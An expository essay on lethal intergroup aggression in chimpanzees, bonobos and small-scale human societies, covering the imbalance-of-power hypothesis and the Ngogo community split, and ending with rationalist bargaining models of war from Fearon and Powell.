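In all three forests, 90 percent of killings happen when numbers are very unequal, so a researcher who recorded only the killings could not tell the forests apart. But imbalance makes a killing 36 times as likely in forest A, makes no difference in forest B, and makes a killing less likely in forest C.

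Forest B is conceivable, because fission-fusion grouping may make most meetings unequal. But it seems unlikely that half of all meetings between neighbours are as lopsided as eight to one, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. To find out how much it explains, researchers need to record the meetings in which nobody died.

Boesch, Crockford and colleagues (2008), in *Intergroup Conflicts Among Chimpanzees in Taï National Park*, report 485 encounters between communities from 1982 to 2005. In 352 of them the chimpanzees only heard their neighbours, and in 133 they saw them. Two encounters led to killings, or 0.4 percent of all encounters and 1.5 percent of those with visual contact. Some encounters were friendly, including visits by mothers with infants. These figures show that killing is rare even between rivals, but they aren't broken down by how unequal the two sides were.

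Patrollers heard or met neighbours on 19 of the 52 Ngogo patrols and attacked on seven. Patrols that approached or attacked had a median of 16 members, compared with 11 for those that fled or avoided contact, but with so few encounters the difference was not statistically significant. The largest patrol, with 27 males, fled after hearing what sounded like a large party, which suggests that the males responded to relative numbers and not just their own. Watts and Mitani recorded no patrol attacking a party that contained an adult or adolescent male. But most contact was by sound, so the researchers usually couldn't count the neighbours.

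Large numbers did not always lead to serious violence. Ngogo chimpanzees foraging in parties of 34 and 43 charged at members of a neighbouring community, but the researchers saw no physical contact either time. At Taï, small patrols were much less likely than large ones to attack the neighbours they encountered, and usually avoided them.

Even a full count of meetings would not show whether an imbalance in numbers causes attacks, because chimpanzees partly choose the numbers on their own side. If males gather in a large party because they are going to raid, the intention to attack causes the imbalance. Imbalance could also make attacks deadlier without making them more frequent. A chimpanzee with several companions may survive an attack that would have killed it alone, and a list of killings would omit that attack.

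### Playback experiments

Playing recorded calls avoids part of this problem, because researchers decide when an "encounter" happens and can count the times when the listeners do nothing. In the experiments mentioned earlier, only parties with at least three adult males approached the call of a strange male. These experiments therefore measure how likely a party is to approach, given the numbers present.

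In *Vocal, gestural and locomotor responses of wild chimpanzees*, Herbinger, Papworth and colleagues ran similar experiments with three communities at Taï, using calls from both familiar neighbours and strangers. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that listeners answered the intruder with loud calls if at least three adult males were present and otherwise stayed silent. They were more cautious towards strangers than towards familiar neighbours, perhaps because a stranger's call reveals little about how many companions he has.

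*Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) found that a model derived from Lanchester's square law predicted which parties were willing to enter a contest. When each side has several chimpanzees, the model predicts that a party should be willing only if it outnumbers its opponents by a factor of at least 1.5.

This threshold is an extrapolation, since the playbacks imitated a single intruder. A ratio of 1.5 also can't by itself explain the playback results, because pairs did not approach even though two males outnumber one by more than that. Pairs may have held back because a male who hears one call can't be sure that the caller is alone.

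A 1.5-to-one advantage also doesn't make killing safe. Suppose nine chimpanzees fight six equally skilled opponents to the finish. Under the square law, the larger side would lose about 2.3 members, a risk of roughly 25 percent for each. At eight to one, the risk is below 1 percent. A party that approaches at 1.5 to one is probably counting on its opponents to leave, as the contest models in the previous section predict. So the playback experiments are good evidence that numbers affect whether chimpanzees confront an intruder, but much weaker evidence about when they will try to kill.

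### What the killers gain

Chimpanzee attackers do not kill whenever the risk to them is low. Wilson and colleagues note that attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and left her alive, although they appeared able to kill her too. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in Issa Valley, Tanzania, in which a party of eight males caught a female with an infant. Five of them took part in killing the infant. The mother tried several times to take it back, and the males drove her off, but she left with only minor injuries.

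The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from Ngogo. Between 1998 and 2008, its chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring communities, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they expanded into that area, adding 6.4 square kilometres (22 percent) to their territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares births and infant deaths in the three years before and after the expansion. It starts the "after" period eight months after the expansion to allow for the length of a pregnancy.

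| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Infants' chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected surviving offspring of a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

After allowing for any change in the number or ages of the females, Wood and colleagues estimated that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as before. More land probably meant more food and less competition for it. The weakened neighbours may also have been less likely to kill infants in return. The males shared in these gains because they fathered all of Ngogo's infants.

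These benefits are part of *V*, the value of the prize in the opening section's rule. They also help explain why males patrol. Watts and Mitani found that males with a larger share of matings patrolled somewhat more often, which makes sense if they had more to gain from safer infants and a larger territory.

The comparison's main weakness is that it covers one community and one expansion, so something else may have changed at the same time. More fruit is the obvious candidate, since earlier work had found a long-term increase in the forest's supply, but Wood and colleagues found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher in the three years after the expansion. The size of the effect is also uncertain because few infants died. The estimated risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 21.5.

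### The Ngogo split

Ngogo itself later provided the strongest evidence that the larger group is not always the attacker. In *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) used 30 years of observations to trace how the community split. It became polarised in 2015 and had separated into a Western and a Central group by 2018. Over the next seven years, the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

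The Western group made all of the recorded attacks, even though it was weaker by any simple count. *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), a summary of the research by Sciency Thoughts, lists 10 males and 22 females over the age of 12 in the Western group in 2018, and 30 males and 39 females in the Central group. The Central males outnumbered the Western males three to one, so under the square law the Western males would have had almost no chance in a single battle between all the males.

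The attacks involved only part of each group. In each one, several Western chimpanzees patrolling Central territory attacked members of the Central group. If eight Western males patrolled together while the 30 Central males were spread over ten parties of three (invented figures again), the patrol would outnumber every party it met by almost three to one, and any male who was alone by eight to one. The local imbalance of power would favour the Western group at every meeting, even though capability asymmetry would favour the Central group.

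The share of males that join a patrol also matters. When Watts and Mitani studied the undivided community in the late 1990s, an average patrol included 39 percent of the community's adult males. In a much smaller community at Taï, the figure was 72 percent. At these rates, a Central patrol would have had about 12 males and a Western patrol about seven. Central would have outnumbered Western by less than two to one on patrol, compared with three to one overall, even before accounting for males caught alone.

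Sandel and colleagues attribute the Western group's success largely to cohesion. Three of its males had stayed together for years before the split, even when they spent time with males who later joined the Central group, and they became the core of the Western group. In Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026), co-author Kevin Lee describes the aggressors as the smaller but more cohesive group. Close bonds might help because more males would join each patrol and each could expect the others to stay and fight.

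Older data from Ngogo give this idea some support. Pairs of males patrolled together more if they also groomed each other more, hunted together more, or more often took each other's side in fights within the community. These correlations remained, though weak (0.10 to 0.17), after Watts and Mitani controlled for how often each male patrolled.

The explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing which group attacked. It is also hard to separate the effect of cohesion from other differences between the groups when there is only one split to study. The primatologist Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 study of killings but did not take part in this one, told Mongabay that the males' ages and kinship within the new groups can affect alliances and conflicts (*Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park*, 2026).

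It is still unclear why the Central group did not kill in return. Its males also patrolled against the Western group, and with 30 of them they should sometimes have been able to bring a large party against a few opponents. Perhaps the Western chimpanzees rarely travelled alone, or the Central males could not rely on one another. The Central group's greater overall strength did not lead it to attack successfully, and the threat of its retaliation did not deter the Western group.

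The split also shows how much hostility matters. Before 2015, males from the two clusters shared a territory and met in parties whose size kept changing, so several males from one cluster must often have had the chance to attack a lone male from the other. Instead they fed, groomed and patrolled together. The killings began only after relations between the clusters had broken down. This is close to a natural experiment on the first of Wrangham's two conditions, although several males died and the dominant male changed around the same time.

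Mongabay reports that Central chimpanzees died at a rate of about 3,376 per 100,000 a year, compared with a median of about 100 in other chimpanzee populations. The toll may be higher, because another 14 adult and adolescent Central males disappeared between 2021 and 2024 with no prior signs of illness. Sandel told Live Science (*Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*) that the attacks continued in 2025 and 2026.

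Lee said the Western group had "reversed their initial numeric disadvantage" and pushed its rivals out of much of the territory they once shared. It's not clear which numbers he meant. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* lists 83 Western and 107 Central chimpanzees in 2018. *When grooming stalls*, a study of communication among males in both groups, lists 84 and 116. If Lee was right, repeated local advantages gradually changed the overall balance as well.

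Researchers have reported only one earlier split of this kind, at Gombe in the 1970s. Over about four years, males of the Kasekela group killed all six adult males and one adult female of the breakaway Kahama group. Observers did not follow the chimpanzees constantly, so they inferred many of the events. Researchers had also been giving the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, a major reason the case remains controversial.

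### Do humans cause the killing?

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, Margaret Power, Robert Sussman and others have argued that lethal violence among chimpanzees results from human activity. Providing plentiful food, such as bananas, draws rivals together, while logging, hunting and disease put communities under stress. If these critics are right, the killings are weak evidence of what natural selection favours when attacks are safe.

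The 2014 comparison partly tested this idea, and its results went against the critics. Communities that researchers had fed did not kill more, and neither did those with higher disturbance ratings. The number of killings per year did not rise over time once Wilson and colleagues accounted for the growing number of communities under study. Ngogo had the highest rate of killing, although nobody had ever fed its chimpanzees and the forest is relatively undisturbed. Boesch and colleagues also report an apparent killing in Loango National Park in Gabon, among chimpanzees not used to human observers.

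Some parts of this reply are weaker than others. Wilson and colleagues point out that no killings occurred at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most, but the chimpanzees there may have had no neighbours to kill, since human settlements surround them and nobody has seen them meet another community. The disturbance rating is also crude. It adds up five scores for things as different as hunting and the loss of predators, and most of these scores were only weakly related to one another. With 18 communities, such a rating could miss a real effect.

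Human influence reached even Ngogo, where a respiratory disease caught from people killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. According to Sciency Thoughts, one of the dead was among the last Western males who still had ties with the Central group. The division was already visible two years earlier, so the epidemic can't have started it, but it may have helped make it permanent.

The evidence favours the view that chimpanzees kill without human provocation, but that doesn't explain the large differences between sites in how often they kill. The chimpanzees at Taï have killed few neighbours, and *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that this was true even when their communities were larger and more crowded. At Issa Valley, 27 chimpanzees used at least 39 square kilometres, less than a sixth of the density at Ngogo, yet they killed a neighbour's infant. Crowding may make killings more common,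 but it doesn't appear to be necessary.

### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they too live in communities with several males and females. In 92 years of combined observation of bonobos, Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing and none that were observed or inferred. At the average chimpanzee rate, we would expect about 21. The difference from bonobos is statistically clear for eastern chimpanzees but not for western ones, who kill less often.

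Bonobos may kill less because they have fewer opportunities. Wilson and colleagues suggest that food conditions let bonobos and western chimpanzees spend more time in groups, which leaves fewer individuals exposed to attack. This would fit the imbalance-of-power hypothesis well. But bonobos also seem to be less hostile to their neighbours. When two bonobo communities meet, they often stay together for long periods, groom each other and share food. If bonobos kill less because they are less hostile, the hypothesis still predicts few killings, but their low rate of killing is not evidence about the effect of unequal numbers.

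An attack in August 2024 at the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo suggests that lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community chased a female from another out of a fruiting vine and attacked her on the ground. She fled and was feeding again less than three hours later, but she had lost her 52-day-old infant. A juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the infant, which appeared unhurt. The juvenile's adolescent brother then dragged and dropped it, and the siblings' mother carried it until it died the next day.

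This is the first documented case of a bonobo infant dying after such an attack. Gareta García and colleagues think the death was probably a by-product of the attack, because nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and the adult female who ended up with it cared for it much as a mother would. The attackers outnumbered the infant's mother five to one, and she survived.

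## Raids and peace in small-scale human societies

Wrangham's hypothesis covers people as well as chimpanzees. Like chimpanzees, hunter-gatherers tend to claim territories and look for food in small parties, so many members of one group may come across a few members of another. In 2012 Wrangham and the anthropologist Luke Glowacki asked whether nomadic hunter-gatherers behave as the "chimpanzee model" implies. According to this model, both species evolved a tendency to kill neighbours when they can do so safely, and people are by nature no more willing than chimpanzees to risk their lives in an attack. If human warriors take greater risks, then under this model they do so because of culture, for example because their society honours the brave or ridicules the fearful.

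### Testing the chimpanzee model

If the model is right, neighbouring groups should be constantly hostile, attackers should strike only when it is safe, and groups that attack successfully should benefit. Wrangham and Glowacki looked for these patterns in ethnographies, detailed descriptions of particular societies written mostly by people who lived among them.

Many nomadic hunter-gatherers in the ethnographic record live beside farmers, herders or states that could easily defeat them. Wrangham and Glowacki left these groups out of their study because they wanted to know how hunter-gatherers treat neighbours who live the same way. They also excluded settled peoples and those who fought on horseback. Seven regions remained: the Andaman Islands, Tasmania, Australia, Tierra del Fuego, western Alaska, Canada and New Guinea.

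Within a society, whose bands share a language and customs, periods of fighting alternated with relaxed peace. Between societies, Wrangham and Glowacki found evidence of war in all seven regions, but they counted fear of strangers or avoidance of border areas as evidence, as well as killings. Fear is evidence that people expected danger, but it does not establish how often anyone attacked. Some neighbouring societies also intermarried or shared food, so the expectation of constant hostility is only partly correct.

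There is less evidence on benefits. In several cases the attackers later occupied their victims' land, but Wrangham and Glowacki knew of no systematic review of whether attackers usually gain.

### War and peace in the Andaman Islands

The Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, fit the model best. In 1858 about 4,950 people lived on Great Andaman in eleven societies, each made up of bands of 40 to 50 people. All were nomadic hunter-gatherers, and none had farmers as neighbours.

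Bands of the same society hunted and feasted together, adopted each other's children and intermarried. Sometimes they fought over resources or to avenge a killing. Raiders would surprise a camp, kill one or two men and withdraw. Afterwards, women led a recognised procedure for making peace.

No such procedure existed between societies, and the anthropologist Raymond Kelly concluded that peace between them was "unattainable". Men were always armed. When small parties from different societies met by accident, those in the larger party typically shot on sight. This closely matches what the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts.

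The contrast between the two kinds of war suggests that opportunity was not enough to keep a war going. Andamanese men had the same weapons and forest cover whichever neighbours they faced, and they must often have met a lone man from another band of their own society. Yet wars between these bands ended. Unlike neighbours from other societies, the bands had relatives in common, a shared language and a way to settle a feud, all of which raise *s*, the value of staying at peace. These all differed at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered most.

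The smaller society was sometimes the aggressor. The Jarawa repeatedly raided the Bea, who outnumbered them at least at first, and took over part of the Bea's territory. But epidemics struck the islands during the same period and may have weakened the Bea too. Of 13 Jarawa attacks, 11 seem to have been responses to trespassing rather than revenge. The smaller side was also the attacker in the Ngogo split.

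### How safe is a raid?

Wrangham and Glowacki found that killings happened mainly in surprise attacks and unequal encounters, and far less often in battles between opposing lines. The table gives the main figures they collected on the risk to attackers. The Waorani and Yanomamö grow crops, so they are not part of the main test.

| People | Evidence | Harm to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Waorani, Ecuador | Raiding histories of 95 warriors and memories of 121 elders | No reports of an attacker killed or badly injured |
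| Yanomamö, Amazonia | An estimate by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon | 5% or fewer killed or injured, mostly injured |
| Andaman Islanders | 13 attacks between societies, which killed six victims | Two wounded |
| Western Alaska | 58 fights between societies | Attackers won 40 and lost 16, and the winners massacred most losing sides |

Waorani raiders were safe during a raid but risked being killed later in retaliation. Over five generations, violence caused 54 percent of men's deaths and 39 percent of women's, largely because each killing led to another. Including this retaliation makes *c* much higher than counting only the raiders' casualties during raids.

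In western Alaska, the attack itself was dangerous. If more than half of the losing attackers died, an attacker's risk of death was well over one in ten per fight, far above the square law's figure for eight against one. Defenders who discovered a raid in time could ambush the raiders, and 7 of 51 raids turned into battles. Survivors may have forgotten some defeats or remembered successful defences especially well, so these proportions are rough.

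The Alaskan evidence is a problem for the claim that people attack only when it is safe. Wrangham and Glowacki answered that culture can lead warriors to accept more danger. They tested this in a later paper, *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare* (2013), using ten hunter-gatherer and ten farming societies. For each society they counted the kinds of benefit warriors could receive, such as livestock, wives, titles or public celebrations. Societies with more kinds of benefit had higher death rates from war. But causation could run the other way, since people who face frequent attacks have good reason to honour their defenders. Ethnographers may also write more about warriors' rewards where there is more war to describe.

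### Who goes raiding, and what they gain

The most detailed numbers come from the Nyangatom, about 30,000 herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. They have had automatic weapons since the late 1980s, so they are a poor model of prehistoric foragers. But nobody can order a Nyangatom man to join a raid, so researchers can study why men volunteer.

For *Formation of raiding parties for intergroup violence* (2016), Glowacki, Isakov and colleagues interviewed all 91 men of raiding age in one area and reconstructed the membership of 39 raids over three years. Parties averaged about seven men. Raiders tried to seize livestock and escape, killing enemies they met if the risk was small. About 80 percent of the raids succeeded.

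Five men led the raids, and every raid included at least one of them. The researchers identified friendships by giving each man three pieces of candy to give anonymously to other men in the study. For each friend who went on a raid, a man was about 19 percentage points more likely to join if the friend was not a leader, and about 7 points more likely if he was. Leaders therefore mattered for starting raids, while friendships with other men had more to do with who joined. The researchers measured friendships only once, so some may have formed through raiding together.

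The total size of a party had no clear effect on a man's decision to join. This is a little surprising if men join because numbers make them safer, but safety depends on how many defenders the party meets, and the study covered only the raiders. It also left out the times when men saw an opportunity and stayed at home.

In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* (2015), Glowacki and Wrangham distinguish the Nyangatom's stealth raids, usually by 4 to 25 men, from their battle raids, which often involve hundreds and aim for overwhelming numerical superiority. Attackers die more often in battle raids. The number of fighters is therefore a poor measure of the attackers' risk, since a small group that goes unnoticed can be safer than hundreds who rely on force.

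Raiding brings a Nyangatom man little immediate profit. Each man captured about four animals on average in a successful raid, or 3.2 per raid counting failed ones. His family must give his bride's family more than 30 cattle, so he would need over nine average raids to supply that many, even if every captured animal were a cow. He also rarely keeps the animals. In 67 percent of a sample of 36 raids, the raider gave all his captured livestock to male relatives on his father's side. The gift entitles him to claim livestock from them later.

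Glowacki and Wrangham compared raiding histories with family size among 120 men. Among the 91 younger men, those who raided more did not have more wives or children. Among the 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest. The delay before raiders benefit from livestock could plausibly explain this difference between younger men and elders. But the sample of elders leaves out men who died young, including any who died raiding, and a prosperous elder may be more likely to be remembered as a great raider. The comparison therefore probably overstates what a young man could expect to gain from raiding.

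### Are most killings acts of war?

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, challenged the chimpanzee model by looking at all killings rather than raids alone. They took 21 nomadic societies from a standard cross-cultural sample and recorded every lethal event in the earliest high-quality ethnographies. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for almost half of the events.

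| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, such as jealousy, a quarrel or revenge on a particular killer | 24 (35%) | 50 (63%) | 74 (50%) |
| Dispute between groups | 38 (55%) | 12 (15%) | 50 (34%) |
| Other, such as family feuds, executions and accidents | 7 (10%) | 17 (22%) | 24 (16%) |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

Only two of the 50 killings between groups were over borders or resources. Where the sources gave clear information, 55 percent of lethal events involved one killer and one victim. In ten societies, no killing involved more than one killer. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most lethal violence in these societies is homicide, and that the evidence contradicts the idea that humans evolved a tendency to form coalitions against neighbours.

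Their data are good evidence against the view that nomadic foragers are constantly at war. They are weaker evidence on whether unequal numbers make an attack more likely. Nomads spend most of their time with their own band, so most opportunities for a fatal quarrel arise there. We would need to know, as with the chimpanzees, how often hostile groups met and how many people were on each side. Several killers attacked a single victim in 31 events, but the victim may have had companions who escaped.

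The economist Samuel Bowles, whose work on prehistoric war Fry and Söderberg had also criticised, argued in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that motives are irrelevant to evolution. When several members of one group kill a member of another, the groups' relative numbers change whether the killers wanted land or revenge. Fry and Söderberg classed 17 cases of revenge on a particular killer as personal. Even if all 17 were attacks by one group on another, reclassifying them alone would raise the share of killings between groups only from 34 to 45 percent, still less than half.

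Bowles also found that Fry and Söderberg had left out some killings. They listed two in the Andamans, both within a single tribe, but an ethnography they cited records that the Jarawa killed four members of other tribes between 1872 and 1902. They also reported totals rather than rates, so a long list of killings may partly reflect a larger population or a fuller record. Bowles measured violence by the share of all deaths due to conflict between groups, and by that measure the Tiwi were less violent than average for the eight societies he had studied.

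The two sides also disagree about state influence. Bowles pointed out that all 21 societies lived at least formally under states, which tried to suppress fighting. In *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* (2014), Fry and Söderberg answered that contact with outsiders does not always reduce violence, and that the introduction of alcohol increased it. We therefore can't assume that earlier foragers fought more.

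Conclusions about raids and peace depend heavily on which societies are sampled. Fry and Söderberg's sample of 21 societies includes the Mbuti, Semang, !Kung and Hadza, who live beside more powerful neighbours, and the Copper Inuit, whom Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, describes as separated from their nearest neighbours by 500 miles of barren coast. The Copper Inuit had 15 lethal events, the most after the Tiwi, but they had almost nobody outside their own society to fight.

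Excluding dominated peoples makes sense for reconstructing prehistoric war, but less so for studying the effects of unequal strength, because these may be cases where inequality prevents fighting. One example is the Semai of Malaysia, who have a reputation for nonviolence. Glowacki cites the ethnographer Robert Dentan's account that they fear attack by outsiders, have resisted violently when conditions favoured them, and usually think that fighting back is useless. This fits the parity prediction, but it explains only why the weak don't attack. The strong may still attack them, and the Semai teach their children to flee strangers, perhaps because outsiders have attacked them before.

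Recent reviews have moved away from treating early humans as either warlike or peaceful. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, concludes that small-scale war is older than farming and that cooperation between groups is also part of human evolution. Hugo Meijer's global review of archaeological evidence, which Lancaster University summarises in *CWD Researcher publishes groundbreaking article on the origins of war*, found that relations between prehistoric groups varied by time and region, with neither constant war nor unbroken peace.

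### What humans add

People can plan an attack, remember an injury for years and make agreements with strangers. The table shows how these abilities change what a would-be attacker faces.

| | Local imbalance of power | Cost of attack | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surprise | Favours the attacker | Lower, unless the victims have warning | Little direct effect |
| Weapons | Depends less on individual strength | Higher if victims can shoot back, lower from ambush | Little direct effect |
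| Revenge | Little direct effect | Higher, but the cost comes later | Lower while a death is unavenged |
| Alliances | Bring more fighters to either side | Higher if the victim's allies retaliate | Higher between allies |
| Trade | Little direct effect | Higher if an attack ends the trade | Higher |
| Rules of peace | Little direct effect | Higher if people punish those who break them | Higher, because peace is more likely to last |

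A planned surprise can create an imbalance in the raiders' favor. Suppose seven raiders approach a camp with ten equally skilled fighters. If all ten are ready, the raiders should lose under the square law. If only two are awake and armed, and the raiders leave before the others can join in, each raider's risk is about 4 percent. Chimpanzees also approach quietly, but they can't agree in advance on when and where to attack.

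Weapons make individual strength less important. *The Conditions Favoring Between-Community Raiding in Chimpanzees, Bonobos, and Human Foragers* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which successful raiding depends mainly on how likely parties of very different strength are to meet. These differences come from both party size and the strength of individuals. If bows or guns reduce the differences between individuals, numbers and surprise should matter more. A lone victim with a bow can also wound an attacker from a distance, which a lone chimpanzee cannot do. Weapons could therefore make raids either more or less common.

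Fear of revenge can deter an attack, but people other than the raiders may suffer most of the harm. Glowacki notes in *The evolution of peace* that one or two people can organise a raid without their wider group knowing. The victims' relatives may then retaliate against anyone in that group. In *The Role of Rewards*, Glowacki and Wrangham cite an estimate that the threat of raids left 47 percent of Kenya's Turkana district virtually unused, including much of its best grazing land. Revenge can also keep violence going after the original dispute is over. Among the Tiwi, 27 of the 69 lethal events belonged to seven strings of killings. Fear of revenge can also make attacks deadlier. In the Solomon Islands, raiders often tried to wipe out or scatter a whole group so that nobody could retaliate.

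Alliances can help attackers or defenders. Andamanese raids that drew on several bands could involve more than 200 men, far more than any single band had. An alliance can also protect a small group, but only if the allies arrive in time or the attackers fear that the allies will retaliate later.

Trade gives both sides something to lose, but it doesn't prove they are at peace. Glowacki points out that individuals often keep trading while their groups are fighting, and that a weak group may trade under intimidation. Archaeologists who find foreign goods at a site therefore can't conclude that its inhabitants had peaceful neighbours.

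Rules can make peace possible even between groups that distrust each other. In northeast Queensland, Aboriginal people could cross another group's land if they carried a message-stick, but without one they risked death. The rule changed how the landowners treated a lone traveller, who was just as outnumbered with or without a message-stick.

Peace is hard to maintain because a few people can start a war. If each of 91 men independently had a 1 percent chance of starting a raid in a given month, the chance that none of them would is only 40 percent. A group that wants peace must therefore restrain its own raiders, or at least convince its neighbours that it will punish any who attack. The Nyangatom figures suggest that restraining a few leaders could prevent many raids, although other men might take their place.

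Agreements can also break down. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* describes four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who migrate to the same pastures and water in dry seasons. Sometimes they agree to share these and to stop stealing each other's animals, and at other times they steal cattle and mount large armed raids. Some of these changes may follow shifts in strength, but we can't tell from a difference in strength alone whether two groups currently have an agreement.

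## Bargaining when one side is stronger

When herders in northern Kenya raid each other instead of sharing pasture, people may die over land that both sides could have used. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this kind of waste as the central puzzle about war. If both sides expect to lose something by fighting, they should be able to divide the prize roughly as a war would and keep whatever the war would have destroyed. Fearon, a political scientist, proved that under broad conditions such a division exists however unequal the two sides are. Explaining an attack therefore requires showing why the victim didn't concede enough to prevent it, even if the attacker would probably have won.

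### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they go to war, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

Now suppose they agree to give A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* > *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which simplifies to *x* < *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer the deal to war if

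*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The shares between these limits form the bargaining range. Its width is (*p* + *b*) − (*p* − *a*) = *a* + *b*, because *p* cancels out. If A becomes stronger, the range moves in A's favour but keeps its width until it reaches the point where A gets everything.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost | B's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Does A prefer an equal split to war? |
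|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.48 to 0.70 | Yes, barely |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 to 1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.88 to 1 | No |

The range narrows when A loses less by fighting. When the sides are equally strong, reducing A's loss from 0.2 to 0.02 shrinks the range from 0.4 to 0.22, though an equal split still falls just inside it. Greater strength pushes the equal split out of the range even if A would still lose a lot by fighting. When A is strong and would also lose little by fighting, it should reject anything below 0.88. B would expect −0.1 from a war, so it would rather give up everything than fight. The formula puts the upper limit at 1.1, but A can't get more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1 and is 0.12 wide.

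A would attack if its only other option were an equal split. But A can also demand a larger share, and B should agree. This avoids war, though it may leave B with almost nothing.

Fearon measures *a* and *b* relative to the value of the prize, so a more valuable prize narrows the range, just as smaller losses from attacking do.

The proof assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the second assumption is rarely a serious problem, since sides can add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A wins such a lottery with probability *p*, each side has the same chance of getting the prize as in a war, and neither suffers the losses of fighting. Powell concludes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided.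 The difficulty is that the loser of the lottery may reject the result and fight anyway.

A bargaining range is also useless to sides that can't negotiate. A chimpanzee caught alone near a border can't offer its attackers part of its community's territory. Fearon's result therefore gives little reason to doubt Wrangham's account of chimpanzees, but it makes that account harder to apply to people, who can make offers.

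### When shares do not match strength

The existing deal may lie outside the bargaining range even when the range is wide. In Powell's 1996 model, the probability of war generally rises with the mismatch between the distribution of benefits and the distribution of power. The probability is zero when each side already has roughly what it could expect to win by force, because neither would gain enough from fighting to make up for its losses.

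Equal strength is therefore safest only if the sides also have equal shares. Suppose A holds 0.9 of the prize, has a 90 percent chance of winning a war and would lose 0.02 by fighting. War is worth 0.88 to A, so A prefers to keep what it has. B holds 0.1 and would also expect less than its share from a war. Now suppose B catches up, so that each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to B, three times its present share, so B has a reason to fight. In the earlier table, unequal strength created a reason to fight because the starting split was equal.

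Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can't both want to fight, so even in a mismatch at least one is satisfied with the status quo. That side can offer the other a concession and still do better than it would by fighting. In Powell's model, the states always reach a deal if each knows how willing the other is to fight.

Other formal models give different results from Powell's. An earlier model by Fearon implies that the balance of power has no effect on the probability of war. In a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, war is least likely when power is uneven, and dissatisfaction with existing shares makes no difference. Powell's model also leaves out third parties and changes in strength over time. Still, its mismatch condition explains how both the parity prediction and its opposite could be right in different cases.

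### Private information

A side may lack the information it needs to find a deal. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds of victory. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own troops. Even if they agree on the odds, one side may not know how much the other is prepared to lose.

Suppose A makes one demand, which B either accepts or resists by going to war. From A's point of view, B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A can make a modest demand of *p* + 0.1, which B will accept in either case, or an ambitious demand of *p* + 0.3, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. The ambitious demand therefore leads to war half the time. On average it gives A

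½(*p* + 0.3) + ½(*p* − *a*) = *p* + 0.15 − *a*/2,

which is more than *p* + 0.1 if *a* is below 0.1.

If the sides are equally strong and war would do 0.2 of damage to A, the modest demand is worth 0.6 to A and the ambitious one 0.55, so A makes the modest demand and avoids the risk of war. If war would do only 0.02 of damage to A, the ambitious demand is worth 0.64, so A makes that one instead. The probability of war then rises from zero to one-half, although the balance of strength hasn't changed.

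Raising A's chance of winning, *p*, to 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't change which demand A prefers, because *p* adds equally to the value of both. But A can't demand more than the whole prize, which limits what it can gain from the ambitious demand. If attacking costs A 0.02, that demand stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.78. At 0.95, B would give up everything even if its cost of fighting were only 0.1. In this example, a low cost of attack makes war more likely but overwhelming strength prevents it, so an agent that gains both could become either more or less likely to attack.

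B can't solve the problem by telling A what war would cost B. If B's cost were 0.3, B would gain by claiming it was 0.1, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon argues that private information is dangerous because of this incentive to mislead, since otherwise the sides could share what they know. A side can make its claims more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but this may also increase the risk of war.

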